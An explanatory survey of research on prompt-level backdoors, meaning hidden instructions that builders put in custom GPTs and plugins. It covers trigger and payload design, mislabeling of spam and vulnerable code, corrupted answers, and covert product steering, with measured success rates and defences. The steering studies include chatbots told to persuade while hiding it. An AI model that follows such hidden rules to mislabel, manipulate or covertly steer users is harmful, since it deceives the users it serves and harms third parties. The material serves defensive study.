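# What hidden instructions in customized AI applications do to the people who use them

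## What a hidden conditional instruction is and whom it can harm

Most people who use a large language model do so through an application that somebody else set up. A shop that wants an assistant for its customers, or a teacher who wants a grammar tutor, doesn't have to train a model. They write a page or so of instructions for a general-purpose model to follow. The result is a customized application. The person who writes the instructions is its builder, and the people who type into it are its users, who normally cannot read those instructions.

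A dishonest builder can add a rule to an AI application's instructions that makes the model act against the user when some condition holds. The rest of the time, the application works as advertised. Such a rule is called a prompt-level backdoor. Researchers have used hidden instructions to make models return false labels, steer purchases and opinions, insert advertisements, write insecure code and send conversations to outsiders.

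The best-known customized applications are OpenAI's custom GPTs, which the company introduced in November 2023. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei et al., 2025) puts the number created since then at over 3 million. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, they will be retired on December 11, 2026, and replaced by a newer format called plugins, though some government and specially approved workspaces will keep them until the end of February 2027. Much of the research concerns custom GPTs, but plugins share the feature that matters here, which is that one person writes text that a model then follows while serving another.

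### How the parts fit together

A customized AI application runs on a model that the builder does not alter. The builder's instructions form the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message in every conversation. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* explains that the builder of a custom GPT can also attach up to 20 reference files, turn on features such as web search or running code, and connect the application to outside services.

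When a message arrives, the application joins the builder's text to the user's and passes the whole to the model. Wei and colleagues write this as

r = f_θ(p_s ⊕ q)

where p_s is the system prompt, q the user's message, ⊕ means joining the two end to end, f_θ is the model with its weights θ (the numbers that training produced), and r is the response. A connected service adds some steps. The model judges whether the request needs the service, picks the relevant function from a description that the builder supplied, and turns the user's words into the structured data that the service expects. This request is a tool call. The service replies, and the model works the reply into its answer.

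Not everyone can read every part:

| Part | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description, sample questions | Builder | Everyone |
| System prompt | Builder | Builder and platform, normally not the user |
| Reference files | Builder | Builder and platform; the user sees what the model draws from them |
| Settings for outside services | Builder | Builder and platform; the user may see a notice or a request for approval |
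| Message | User | User and platform, plus any outside service that receives part of it |

The barriers in the table can fail in both directions. Wei and colleagues tested 10,000 custom GPTs and got 98.8% of them to disclose their instructions by asking specially written questions. A determined user could therefore often find a hidden rule, but someone who wants help with a recipe has no reason to look for one. OpenAI says that builders cannot view individual conversations, but relevant parts of a user's input may go to a connected service, and the company does not audit what the service does with them. Of the 1,568 GPTs in Wei and colleagues' sample that used outside services, 738 collected users' queries. This can be necessary, since a weather service needs a user's question in order to answer it. The same study identified only 8 GPTs that collected personal data their stated function did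 not need.

Plugins can let users inspect the instructions they install. A plugin can contain agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that teach the model a task. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* tells users to review a plugin's description, skills and apps before installing it, and anyone who uploads a downloaded skill can open the folder on their own computer. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* adds that the company scans uploads but the scan should not replace the user's own review. It is unclear how many users will read a folder of instructions and code before installing it. Some creators can also move a GPT's instructions and files into a plugin, and a bad rule in those instructions could move with them.

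### Trigger and payload

Suppose the builder of a recipe assistant adds a rule that whenever a user mentions soup, the answer must end with a fact about penguins. The word "soup" is the trigger, the condition that activates the rule, and the penguin fact is the payload, what the model does in response. A user who only asks about cakes could use the assistant for years without seeing the payload.

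Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced attacks of this type on customized applications in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*. They distinguished triggers by what the model has to recognize. A trigger can be a word, such as "soup", or a sentence form, such as any sentence that opens with a "when" or "if" clause. It can also be a topic, so that every question about winter food sets the rule off, whatever words the user chooses. Zhang and colleagues rank the three in that order from least to most stealthy, with topics hardest to spot because the text contains nothing odd.

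Who supplies the trigger seems at least as important for judging harm. Ordinary people never type a meaningless string of letters, so a rule triggered by one has no effect until somebody adds the string to the input on purpose. A spammer who knew the string could add it to messages to get them past a filter. Users set off a topic trigger themselves by raising the topic. The choice of topic also determines who is harmed, since a rule about debt affects people with debts.

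A conditional rule is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI's own guidance recommends the pattern "When X happens → do Y" for instructions with several steps, and any AI shop assistant with a returns policy will contain something similar. OpenAI's plugin format also has a condition built in, since the model at first sees only a skill's name and description and loads the full instructions when a request matches. Searching for the word "if" will therefore turn up mostly legitimate rules, so a reviewer looking for hidden ones has to work out what each condition does to the user.

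### Why the model itself stays the same

In the formula above, a prompt-level backdoor changes p_s and leaves θ unchanged. The model carries out the bad rule with the same ability to follow instructions that makes customized applications possible, and the builder needs only the model access that the platform gives everyone.

The older kind of backdoor changes θ. An attacker plants it by tampering with the training data or the training process, which takes time and computing power and usually serves one task. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained to ignore the user's request and recite a line from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a trigger appeared. About 5% of the training examples paired the trigger with this payload. An equal share paired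 inputs close in meaning to the trigger with ordinary helpful answers, so that the model would learn where the condition ended. A builder can get a comparable effect by writing a sentence in the prompt. That sentence is also much easier to remove, because anyone who obtains the prompt can read it and delete it, whereas nobody can find a trained backdoor by reading the model's several billion numbers.

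A prompt-level backdoor also differs from prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads. An injected instruction has to draw the model away from what the builder asked for, while a builder's hidden rule is already among the instructions the model is supposed to follow. The hidden rule also lasts longer. Guo and Cai (2025) point out in *System Prompt Poisoning* that an attack through a single user's input compromises the answer to that input or similar ones, while a corrupted system prompt can affect every conversation that follows.

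### Who bears the damage

In the simplest case, a dishonest builder harms an innocent user. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GPT that checks tax forms. The user uploads a form and asks for corrections. The GPT fixes the grammar, but also changes the social security number to a wrong one and sends the private data to an outside party.

Zhang and colleagues consider a different victim, a business that buys a customized model from a supplier and builds it into its own product without seeing the instructions. The harm then reaches the business's customers, who may not know that the supplier exists. Hidden instructions can also harm people who never use the application, such as the senders of legitimate messages that a mail filter has been instructed to mark as spam.

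The builder can also be a victim. Guo and Cai describe outsiders who alter an honest builder's system prompt by exploiting a flaw in the application, corrupting a software library it depends on, or intercepting the traffic between the application and the model. To the user, this looks the same as a dishonest builder. The remedy is different, because an honest builder who finds the change will want to remove it.

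### Three kinds of evidence

Published results on hidden instructions fall into three kinds that support different conclusions, so the following sections label each result by kind.

A conditional rule in a prompt is a prompt-level backdoor in the strict sense. When the trigger appears, the application carries out the payload, and otherwise it behaves normally. Zhang and colleagues experimented with backdoors of this kind.

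An always-on instruction is also in the prompt but acts in every conversation. Guo and Cai's simplest attack, for example, lowers the score of every sentence in a sentiment-rating task. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses always-on instructions, in 100 pairs of system prompts. The user's question is the same within each pair, but the hidden directive is harmless in one prompt and harmful in the other. The harmful directives include promoting a fictional investment product and introducing a subtle weakness into code.

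Guo and Cai's formal definition helps to show how the two relate. They call a system prompt s^p poisoned, relative to the honest prompt s^t, if there is some set X of user messages such that

f(s^p, x) ≠ f(s^t, x) for every x in X.

The instruction is always-on if X contains every possible message, and a backdoor if X contains only the messages with a trigger. Some cases are borderline, such as one of Guo and Cai's attacks, which puts wrongly scored examples about dates and weather into the prompt. No rule states a condition, but they expect the attack to distort mainly the scores of sentences on those topics.

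The third kind is conditional behavior placed in the model's weights, an agent's saved memory, or files shipped with a model. The Voldemort experiment is one example. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes another, in which researchers planted instructions in the stored state of AI agents, where the instructions stayed until a later session met the condition.

In many public demonstrations, the payload is always on. These demonstrations show that a model will deliver the payload, but not that it would withhold it until a trigger appeared. They also give little evidence of how long a rule could stay undiscovered, because the first person to test the application could see an always-on payload. A payload that works all the time may not work as well behind a condition. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, the attack succeeded in 12% of cases when the condition was a particular tool call. When the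 condition was a cue about time, it succeeded in 88% of cases on one model and 82% on another, with 50 cases per type of trigger. Those agents kept their instructions in memory, so the percentages do not carry over to system prompts, but the choice of trigger can clearly matter a great deal.

### Measuring success, harm and visibility

The standard measure of whether a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In slightly simplified notation, Zhang and colleagues define it as

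ASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[M(x′_i) = y_t]

Here x′_1 to x′_N are N inputs that contain the trigger, M(x′_i) is the application's output for x′_i, y_t is the output the attacker wants, and the bracket equals 1 if M(x′_i) matches y_t and 0 otherwise.

The number has to be compared with a baseline. If an application sorts reviews into positive and negative, random guessing produces the attacker's label half the time, so a score of 0.5 is no evidence that the attack works, and 0.6 is only weak evidence. If the payload is an unusual sentence that no model would produce by accident, the baseline is practically zero. A model that ignores the hidden rule and classifies every review correctly can also score 0.5, if the attacker wants "negative" and half of the triggered reviews really are negative.

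Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the application handles correctly. It is most useful when compared with the accuracy of the same application without the hidden rule, because ordinary users have little to notice if the gap is small. Clean accuracy is meaningless for an always-on instruction, because the instruction applies to every input.

Neither figure measures how often the trigger appears in conversations. The expected number of harmful events is roughly the number of conversations, times the share that contain the trigger, times the attack success rate. A laboratory test can measure the attack success rate, but the other two factors depend on how people use a real application. Even an attack that always succeeds when triggered does no harm if users never type the trigger word.

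In later sections, harm covers the loss from a single event, the number of people the rule reaches, and whether the victim can undo the loss. Visibility describes where a user could find a sign that something went wrong. The sign may appear in the answer itself, only in the interface around it (such as a request to approve a connection), only in code or logs, or nowhere the user can look. A sign is something a user could recognize as wrong without already knowing the right answer, so a false label that looks like an honest one doesn't count, even though it is on the screen.

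Payloads in the same application can differ greatly in how easily the user can notice and undo them. In Tao and colleagues' tax example, the altered social security number appears in the returned form, where a careful person would catch it and could correct it before filing. The data transfer would be visible at most as a notice in the interface, and that notice may reveal little. In another of their demonstrations, the chat page showed only the website's domain, not the full address. The user cannot undo the transfer once the data has been sent.

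## Returning a wrong label or answer

A wrong label is the easiest payload to measure because the researcher already knows the right label for every test input and only has to count how often the hidden rule changed it. Zhang and colleagues began with labels in their 2024 experiments, and most later studies reuse part of their design.

### The 2024 experiments

In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker supplies customized applications to other businesses. Suppliers commonly keep their instructions secret to protect their intellectual property, so the customer has no reason to be suspicious of secrecy alone. The attacker wants the application to handle ordinary inputs well enough that the customer keeps using it.

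The researchers tested six models. Anyone can download three of them (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B), while GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku run on their developers' computers. The inputs came from five standard text datasets: 800 sentences to sort by sentiment (SST-2), 400 text messages to sort into spam and legitimate (SMS), 4,000 news items on four topics (AGNews), 2,800 descriptions in 14 categories such as village and film (DBPedia), and 1,200 product reviews in six product categories (Amazon).

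For the word trigger, the researchers put a meaningless word at the start of each test input. For the sentence-form trigger, a program rewrote each input to open with a subordinate clause. For the topic trigger, they left the inputs as they were and switched the task to judging sentiment. The hidden rule required the same verdict for every text on the chosen topic, whatever the text said.

Some of the results are below. "Chance" is the attack success rate that random guessing would produce.

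| Hidden rule | Model | Accuracy without the rule | Clean accuracy with it | Attack success | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word → "legitimate" (SMS) | LLaMA2 | 0.800 | 0.782 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Word → "legitimate" (SMS) | GPT-4 | 0.973 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Word → "village" (DBPedia) | LLaMA2 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.071 |
| Word → "village" (DBPedia) | GPT-4 | 0.926 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.071 |
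| Sentence form → "film" (DBPedia) | LLaMA2 | 0.720 | 0.801 | 0.381 | 0.071 |
| Sentence form → "film" (DBPedia) | GPT-4 | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.914 | 0.071 |
| Word → "toys and games" (Amazon) | Mixtral | 0.723 | 0.769 | 0.293 | 0.167 |
| Toy reviews → "negative" (Amazon) | GPT-4 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Legitimate messages → "negative" (SMS) | GPT-4 | 0.940 | 0.865 | 0.585 | 0.500 |

On the text messages, the word trigger worked every time on all six models, whether the target label was "legitimate" or "spam". Accuracy on messages without the trigger usually changed by a few points. Sometimes it rose, so the wording of the prompt seems to affect accuracy apart from the hidden rule. The largest drop on this task was from 0.943 to 0.835, on Claude 3 Haiku with "spam" as the target, and a careful buyer might have noticed it.

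The attack was much less reliable elsewhere. LLaMA2 on DBPedia produced the attacker's label in 57% to 89% of cases with the word trigger and only 38% to 59% with the sentence form. That is far above chance, but an attacker who needs a particular input to be mislabeled would often fail. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLaMA2 could not follow the more complex rule, or that the longer instructions needed for 14 categories produced more stray outputs. In the last row of the table, GPT-4 barely beat chance for a different reason. A topic rule works only if the model can recognize the topic, and the models had trouble telling legitimate messages from spam in that test.

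More capable models generally followed the hidden rule more reliably. With the word trigger on DBPedia, GPT-4 returned the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time for all four labels tested, while LLaMA2 averaged about 74%. When the researchers placed the rule in a prompt of 1,084 words instead of 61, attack success on the sentiment task fell from 96.7% to 48.3% on LLaMA2 and stayed at 100% on GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to better instruction-following, which makes sense because a model that fails to follow parts of a long prompt will miss malicious rules as well as legitimate ones. However, with the sentence trigger on DBPedia, Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, had higher success rates (94.6% to 96.7%) than GPT-4 (85.1% to 91.9%).

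Success rates also depend on details of the prompt. Moving the rule to another place in the instructions cut the word trigger's success rate on GPT-4 from 0.995 to 0.595 on the Amazon reviews. Repeating the trigger word raised the rate on LLaMA2 and roughly halved it on Mistral. Each success rate therefore applies to one prompt on one model, and another builder's rule could work noticeably better or worse.

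### A spam filter with a hidden exception

Take the GPT-4 spam filter in the second row of the table. It has a clean accuracy of 0.958, and it passes every message that contains the trigger word. Suppose that it handles 10,000 messages and that 50 of them are spam with the trigger. The filter gets all 50 wrong and 95.8% of the rest right:

overall accuracy = (9,950 × 0.958 + 50 × 0) / 10,000 ≈ 0.953

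The hidden rule has lowered overall accuracy from 95.8% to about 95.3%. A company that tests the filter on its own old messages will see no drop, because none of them contain the trigger. A random sample of 400 live messages would contain only about two with the trigger, along with roughly 17 ordinary mistakes, and there is a 13% chance that it would contain no triggered messages. Chance alone can move the measured accuracy by two percentage points either way in a sample of that size.

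The company could learn more by comparing the filter with a version without hidden instructions, but it doesn't have one. The gap is also small, since such a version scored 0.973 in the experiment, a difference of six messages in 400.

A filter that was 95.8% accurate on those 50 messages would have let about two through, so the rule lets in about 48 more. These are a nuisance if they are advertisements, but if they are phishing messages, a few of the recipients could lose their savings.

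### Whom a wrong label harms

The owner of the inbox can at least see the unwanted message, although it looks like any other mistake by the filter. The opposite rule, which labels legitimate messages as spam, is harder to notice because those messages would normally go to a folder that people seldom open. The sender never sees the label and may think that nobody wanted to reply. Zhang and colleagues also measured 1.000 on GPT-4 with "spam" as the target label. A topic trigger would suit this rule better than a meaningless word, which somebody would have to get into the sender's message.

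When an application turns many labels into a score, individual mistakes become even harder to find. In the toy-review test, GPT-4 marked every toy review negative while judging 96.2% of the other reviews correctly. If a shop ranked its products this way, toy makers would lose sales, and customers who had praised a toy would never learn that the shop had counted their reviews as negative. Someone would probably notice a rule this broad, because every toy would score badly. A rule about one product would be harder to notice, but Zhang and colleagues tested only whole categories.

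The same thing could happen in content moderation, although none of these studies tested it. A person whose post is removed might get a notice, but would not learn from it that a hidden rule had labeled the post based on its topic. A human moderator who saw the label would have no reason to suspect it more than any other.

When the label concerns software, the harm can reach people even further removed from the application. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2024 word rule to an application that checks code for security flaws. With the trigger present, the application called vulnerable code "safe" in 97.2% of cases on average across four models. Without the hidden rule, the same trigger produced "safe" in 3.7% of cases, so the rule caused nearly all of the effect. The test used only 47 code samples, and accuracy on inputs without the trigger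 was poor both without the rule (0.463) and with it (0.435). A developer who trusted the label would release the flawed code, and the people who use the finished program would be harmed without knowing that anyone had checked it.

An attacker can supply the trigger without an account on the victim's system. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose assistant reads incoming emails, support tickets and documents. Anyone can email the company, and the assistant routinely processes the message. An employee may then act on the output or save it in a knowledge base for colleagues to reuse. An error saved there becomes part of the company's records, and correcting it means finding everything that relied on it.

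### Wrong answers to questions

Zhang and colleagues also tried their word trigger on tasks without a fixed list of labels. In translation and summarizing, the payload was a refusal to help, and in arithmetic word problems it was a number chosen in advance. The refusal appeared in at least 99% of triggered translation requests on every model. In summarizing, the rate was 100% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku but 27.5% on Mistral. In arithmetic, it ranged from 8.5% on Mixtral to 94% on GPT-4. The rate was zero under honest instructions, so the hidden instructions caused even the low rates.

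They then added the refusal rule to the instructions of a writing assistant from the GPT Store and tested the altered version privately. It refused 85% of triggered requests. On the other requests, a standard measure of summary quality barely changed, from 0.374 to 0.372. A user would notice a refusal at once and could go to another application. Returning the preset number is worse, because people who ask for a calculation usually don't know the result and may not notice that it's wrong.

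With multiple-choice questions, the attacker again has a fixed target. In *SLIP*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) planted misleading worked examples in the instructions so that the application picks answer C whenever the trigger appears. On common-sense questions, the attack succeeded in 94.67% of cases on DeepSeek-V3 and 62% on Claude 3. On a broader test of academic knowledge, it succeeded in 43.86% of cases on GPT-3.5.

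A hidden prompt can also target particular questions, so that a user triggers it by asking one. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) picked trivia questions that a model normally answered correctly and looked for prompts that would spoil those answers while leaving others intact. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. With an altered prompt, Llama2-13B scored 32.66 on new phrasings of the target questions and 66.77 on 1,000 unrelated ones. It scored 85.00 on the unrelated questions with an ordinary prompt, so this attack, unlike most of the label rules, made the whole application noticeably worse. The individual errors can still look plausible. One altered prompt led DeepSeek-7B to describe Christian Doppler, an Austrian, as a German physicist. An altered chat template, a file that formats conversations for a downloadable model, can also cause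 wrong factual answers.

Guo and Cai worked mostly with always-on instructions. In one test, they used the system prompt to tell the models that all statements were true, and the models answered "True" to every logic question. In another, they told the models that the code had no vulnerabilities, and the models missed flaws that the same models had previously found. Blunt instructions like these worked on every task and model in the study, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Guo and Cai grade each attack as highly, partly or not effective, so their results can't be compared with the percentages above.

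A subtler attack by Guo and Cai gave the model examples with correct conclusions but faulty reasoning. In a task about comparing decimals, the examples treated the digits after the point as a whole number, which would make 7.18 greater than 7.8. The attack affected large reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, less than ordinary ones. The reasoning models sometimes derived the correct steps first, then went back and forth when the examples contradicted them. Asking DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, to think step by step did not help. In the decimals task, users could block the attack only by spelling out the correct procedure, and users who can do that have little need for the application.

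### Whether the pattern holds on newer models

Later studies reproduced the basic result. Wu and colleagues repeated the three 2024 triggers on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3, and added the attack with worked examples. The average success rate on classification tasks was 90.20%. On DeepSeek-V3, which was not in the original study, the word trigger succeeded in 99.3% to 100% of cases on three datasets. The most recent measurements come from Chen and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3 between December 2025 and March 2026. Their 97.2% result for mislabeled code shows that the plain word rule still worked after two years of newer models.

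The link with capability is less consistent. Wei, Fan and colleagues used the word trigger on DBPedia with seven models and measured rates of 17.93% on Mistral 7B, between 63% and 73% on five others, and 100% on GPT-4. The lowest and highest rates fit the 2024 finding, but in the middle range, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters had a slightly lower rate than one with 14 billion. A rate measured in one study also can't be relied on to hold in another. With the same target label, Zhang and colleagues had measured 87.6% on a Mistral 7B model and 99.9% on GPT-3.5, while Wei, Fan and colleagues measured 17.93% and 71.43%. The two teams wrote different prompts, which may matter as much as the choice of model.

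The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites the BackdoorLLM benchmark, in which models with stronger reasoning were also more vulnerable to backdoors. But among the strongest models, the differences do not follow capability in any simple way. Chen and colleagues also tested less explicit rules on code in four programming languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled triggered code "safe" in 5% to 21% of cases, depending on the language, compared with 55% to 84% for GPT-5.4 and 61% to 79% for Mistral Large 3. It is unclear whether Claude missed the rule or recognized it and declined to follow it. These results support the claim that a model has to be good enough at following instructions before a hidden rule works reliably, but not the stronger claim that smarter models are always easier to misuse.

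Newer work also uses more natural triggers. Wei, Fan and colleagues used whole styles of writing, including biblical, legal and informal English. On the news items, biblical style produced the wrong label in 96.68% of cases on average over the seven models. Few people write emails in that style, so an attacker would mostly have to supply the trigger. Informal English produced the wrong label in 93.21% of cases on GPT-4 in the DBPedia test, and a hidden instruction triggered by it could penalize people for the way they normally write.

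### Finding the rule or blocking its effect

Zhang and colleagues proposed one defence for platforms and one for users. For platforms, a language model checks each sentence of an application's instructions for whether it would manipulate the output under some condition. They put a word-trigger rule into 198 real prompts from the GPT Store, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught every one. The two models also flagged 5.8% and 7.7% of the harmless prompts, respectively. In an earlier version of the check, which judged each prompt as a whole, GPT-4 missed 15% of the malicious prompts and flagged 25% of the harmless ones.

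With 3 million GPTs, a false-alarm rate of 5.8% would wrongly flag about 174,000 honest applications. If one GPT in 10,000 had a hidden rule, only about one flag in 580 would be correct. Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical. They may be too pessimistic, since a platform could run a slower second check on only the flagged prompts, but they did not measure one. They also tested the first check only on word rules, which are the easiest to spot.

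The proposed defence for users is to start each input with an instruction to ignore the hidden rule. This helped in some cases and did almost nothing in others. For the word trigger on GPT-3.5, attack success went from 0.998 to 0.985. For a topic trigger, the reported average over the five models other than GPT-4 fell from 0.980 to 0.617. The starting figure is odd, because the paper's main results list only 0.490 to 0.875 for the same topic and label on those models. The defensive instruction also referred to the hidden rule by its heading in the prompt, which a real user would not know.

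Users can instead filter the input for words that look out of place. One existing filter found 96% to 97% of the word triggers in the news items, DBPedia descriptions and product reviews, but only 25% in the text messages, perhaps because text messages are full of odd words. It caught at most 22% of the sentence-form triggers. It can't detect topic triggers, because they add no out-of-place words to the input.

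Wu and colleagues tried to recover the right label without finding the rule. Their method has the model pick out key phrases, score each phrase against the possible labels, discard outlying scores, and average the rest. This cut average attack success from 90.20% to 25.13%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 87.15%. Asking the model to reason step by step left attack success at 85.00%. A query took about ten seconds with the method, the user must know the list of labels, and it does not yet work for open-ended answers. It also works less well on short texts. When the sentence-form trigger had shortened the product reviews, the attack still succeeded about half the time.

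Automated review has improved since 2024, at least at detecting the original 2024 rules. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged all three types in every run and raised no false alarms on their honest counterparts. The sample was much smaller and tidier than 198 real prompts, so it doesn't settle how many honest builders a platform would wrongly accuse. The purpose of the 2024 rules is also obvious from their wording. When Chen and colleagues used an automated process to produce less obvious rules, reviewing models missed them in 60% to 100% of runs, so a clean review is weak evidence that an application has no hidden rule.

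## Steering what the user buys

A recommendation is harder to check than a spam filter's label because it is seldom simply right or wrong. A shopping assistant with a hidden instruction to favor one product can push it without saying anything false, and the user may never learn that a better option existed. The experiments in this section all use always-on instructions, except some at the end that involve instructions planted in an assistant's memory.

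### How true sentences can mislead

Suppose a user asks which headphones to buy and the builder has told the model to favor one brand. The model can leave a cheaper rival off the list or put the favored brand first. It can write a warm paragraph about the favored pair and half a line about the rival. It can mention that the rival has a short cable and omit that the favored pair has one too. These answers would mislead the user about which pair to buy even if every sentence in them were true.

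An assistant can also steer shoppers before it recommends anything, through its choice of what to ask. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated an assistant that asks the shopper one question and then picks between two products. In one example, headphones A and B have the same battery life, but B is more comfortable and A is much better on a third feature. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the third feature truthfully answers "comfort", which makes B look like the right choice. On Li's scale, A is worth 0.760 to that shopper and B is worth 0.525.

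Across 40 test cases, the simulated shoppers got the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question designed to favor the sponsor. The part of the program that made the final pick had no information about which product was sponsored. An AI judge rated every recommendation in 20 of the slanted conversations as consistent with the shopper's answer, although five of them left the shopper clearly worse off. A reviewer who only checks whether the advice fits the conversation would miss this kind of steering. A milder instruction, which mentioned the sponsor but told the assistant to stay helpful, changed no choices. Li invented the shoppers' preferences, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown.

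### An experiment with a real choice of book

The best evidence on real shoppers comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the US who regularly read e-books, and each browsed a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. A random fifth of the displayed books were "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the others on average. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

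Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
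| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored. It is the average of every participant's share, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a significant difference, but moving from a search box to a chatbot did not. Salvi and colleagues ran each chatbot on one of five models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2). The instruction worked on every model, and they found no significant differences between the five, so a builder would not have to find an unusually compliant one.

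In a shop with 1,000 customers, these rates would produce 224 sponsored choices with ordinary search, 612 with a persuasive chatbot and 407 with one that hides its intent. When asked afterwards, 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those who used the hidden version said they had noticed any bias. In the shop, 14.6% would be 146 customers. Even if all of them had chosen a sponsored book, another 261 would have chosen one without noticing any bias.

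The figure of 146 may even overstate how visible the hidden steering was. The detection scores imply that roughly 12% of people using ordinary search also reported bias, so some shoppers seem to suspect it in any shop. The books these people named were sponsored only about a quarter of the time, which is close to what guessing would produce.

For every 1,000 customers, a seller who hid the persuasion would lose 205 sponsored choices and avoid 77 reports of bias. With plain persuasion, at least 389 customers (612 minus 223) choose a sponsored book and notice no bias, nearly as many as the 407 who choose one under hidden persuasion. A seller who only wanted sales would do better not to hide the persuasion, but hiding it makes more sense for one worried about complaints or an investigation.

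It is less clear that the shoppers were harmed. After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions and by 1.2 points in the search version. Salvi and colleagues may be right to conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, but participants may not have cared much which book they got. In every version, most preferred $1 to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40. People might react differently to being steered toward the wrong laptop or insurance policy.

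Participants made these choices believing they would get the book. The researchers discovered only after collecting the data that they could not deliver e-books, so they paid participants the price of the chosen book in cash instead.

### Why hiding the intent made persuasion weaker

Salvi and colleagues compared how the chatbots described sponsored books with how they described other books in the same conversation. Three AI models labeled the techniques in each description, and the researchers counted a technique only if all three agreed.

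| Difference in treatment | Told to persuade | Told to persuade and to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the shopper's own tastes, more often for sponsored books | 65 points | 33 points |
| Caveats and warnings, more often for other books | 55 points | 38 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions, more often for other books | 42 points | 8 points |
| Extra length of sponsored descriptions | 67 words | 29 words |

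The chatbots that had to hide their intent treated the books more evenly. This probably made the steering harder to notice, since a glowing paragraph next to a one-line description looks odd, but it also removed much of what seems to have made the steering work. Playing down the other books was more strongly associated with a sponsored choice than praising the sponsored book. A conversation was 20.9 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice when the chatbot used caveats only against the other books than when it used them equally. The difference was 18.9 points when only the other books got minimal descriptions, and 11.8 points when only the sponsored book was linked to the shopper's tastes.

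The two versions differed by 20.5 points in how often people chose a sponsored book. Accounting for the techniques shrank the gap to 8.8 points, and adding measures such as length and tone reduced it to 1.7. These are associations, because the chatbots picked their techniques in response to each shopper. A shopper already keen on a sponsored book might have prompted a more personal pitch. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that a builder will find it hard to achieve both full persuasive power and full concealment.

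The chatbots rarely contradicted the catalog, though they did so 3 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books. Plausible claims that nobody could verify from the catalog, such as praise from unnamed critics, appeared 43 points more often in those descriptions. A shopper would have trouble spotting either kind of claim without looking the book up elsewhere.

### Other tests of covert instructions

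An earlier experiment shows that an assistant can steer buyers without lying. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) told a GPT-4 shopping assistant to nudge people subtly toward one of two products and not to lie. They estimate that about 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had pushed the other one. In this test, 61% noticed the steering, far more than in the bookshop, perhaps because lopsided treatment is easier to see with only two products. The assistant still significantly shifted the choices of those who noticed. The purchase was hypothetical.

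Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied choices where the favored option was bad for the user. Their 233 participants discussed imaginary financial or emotional decisions with an assistant. In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim. With a neutral assistant, they did so in 28% or 36% of cases (the abstract and the results section give different figures). Among participants who discussed money with an assistant that had a simple hidden aim, 86.8% still called it helpful. Giving the assistant a set of established psychological tactics did not lead to more harmful choices, so a builder would not need expertise in manipulation.

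In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's use of manipulative techniques predicts its influence on people. The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about finance, health or public policy, in some cases with instructions to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behavior. Counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a poor way for reviewers to find the applications that do the most harm.

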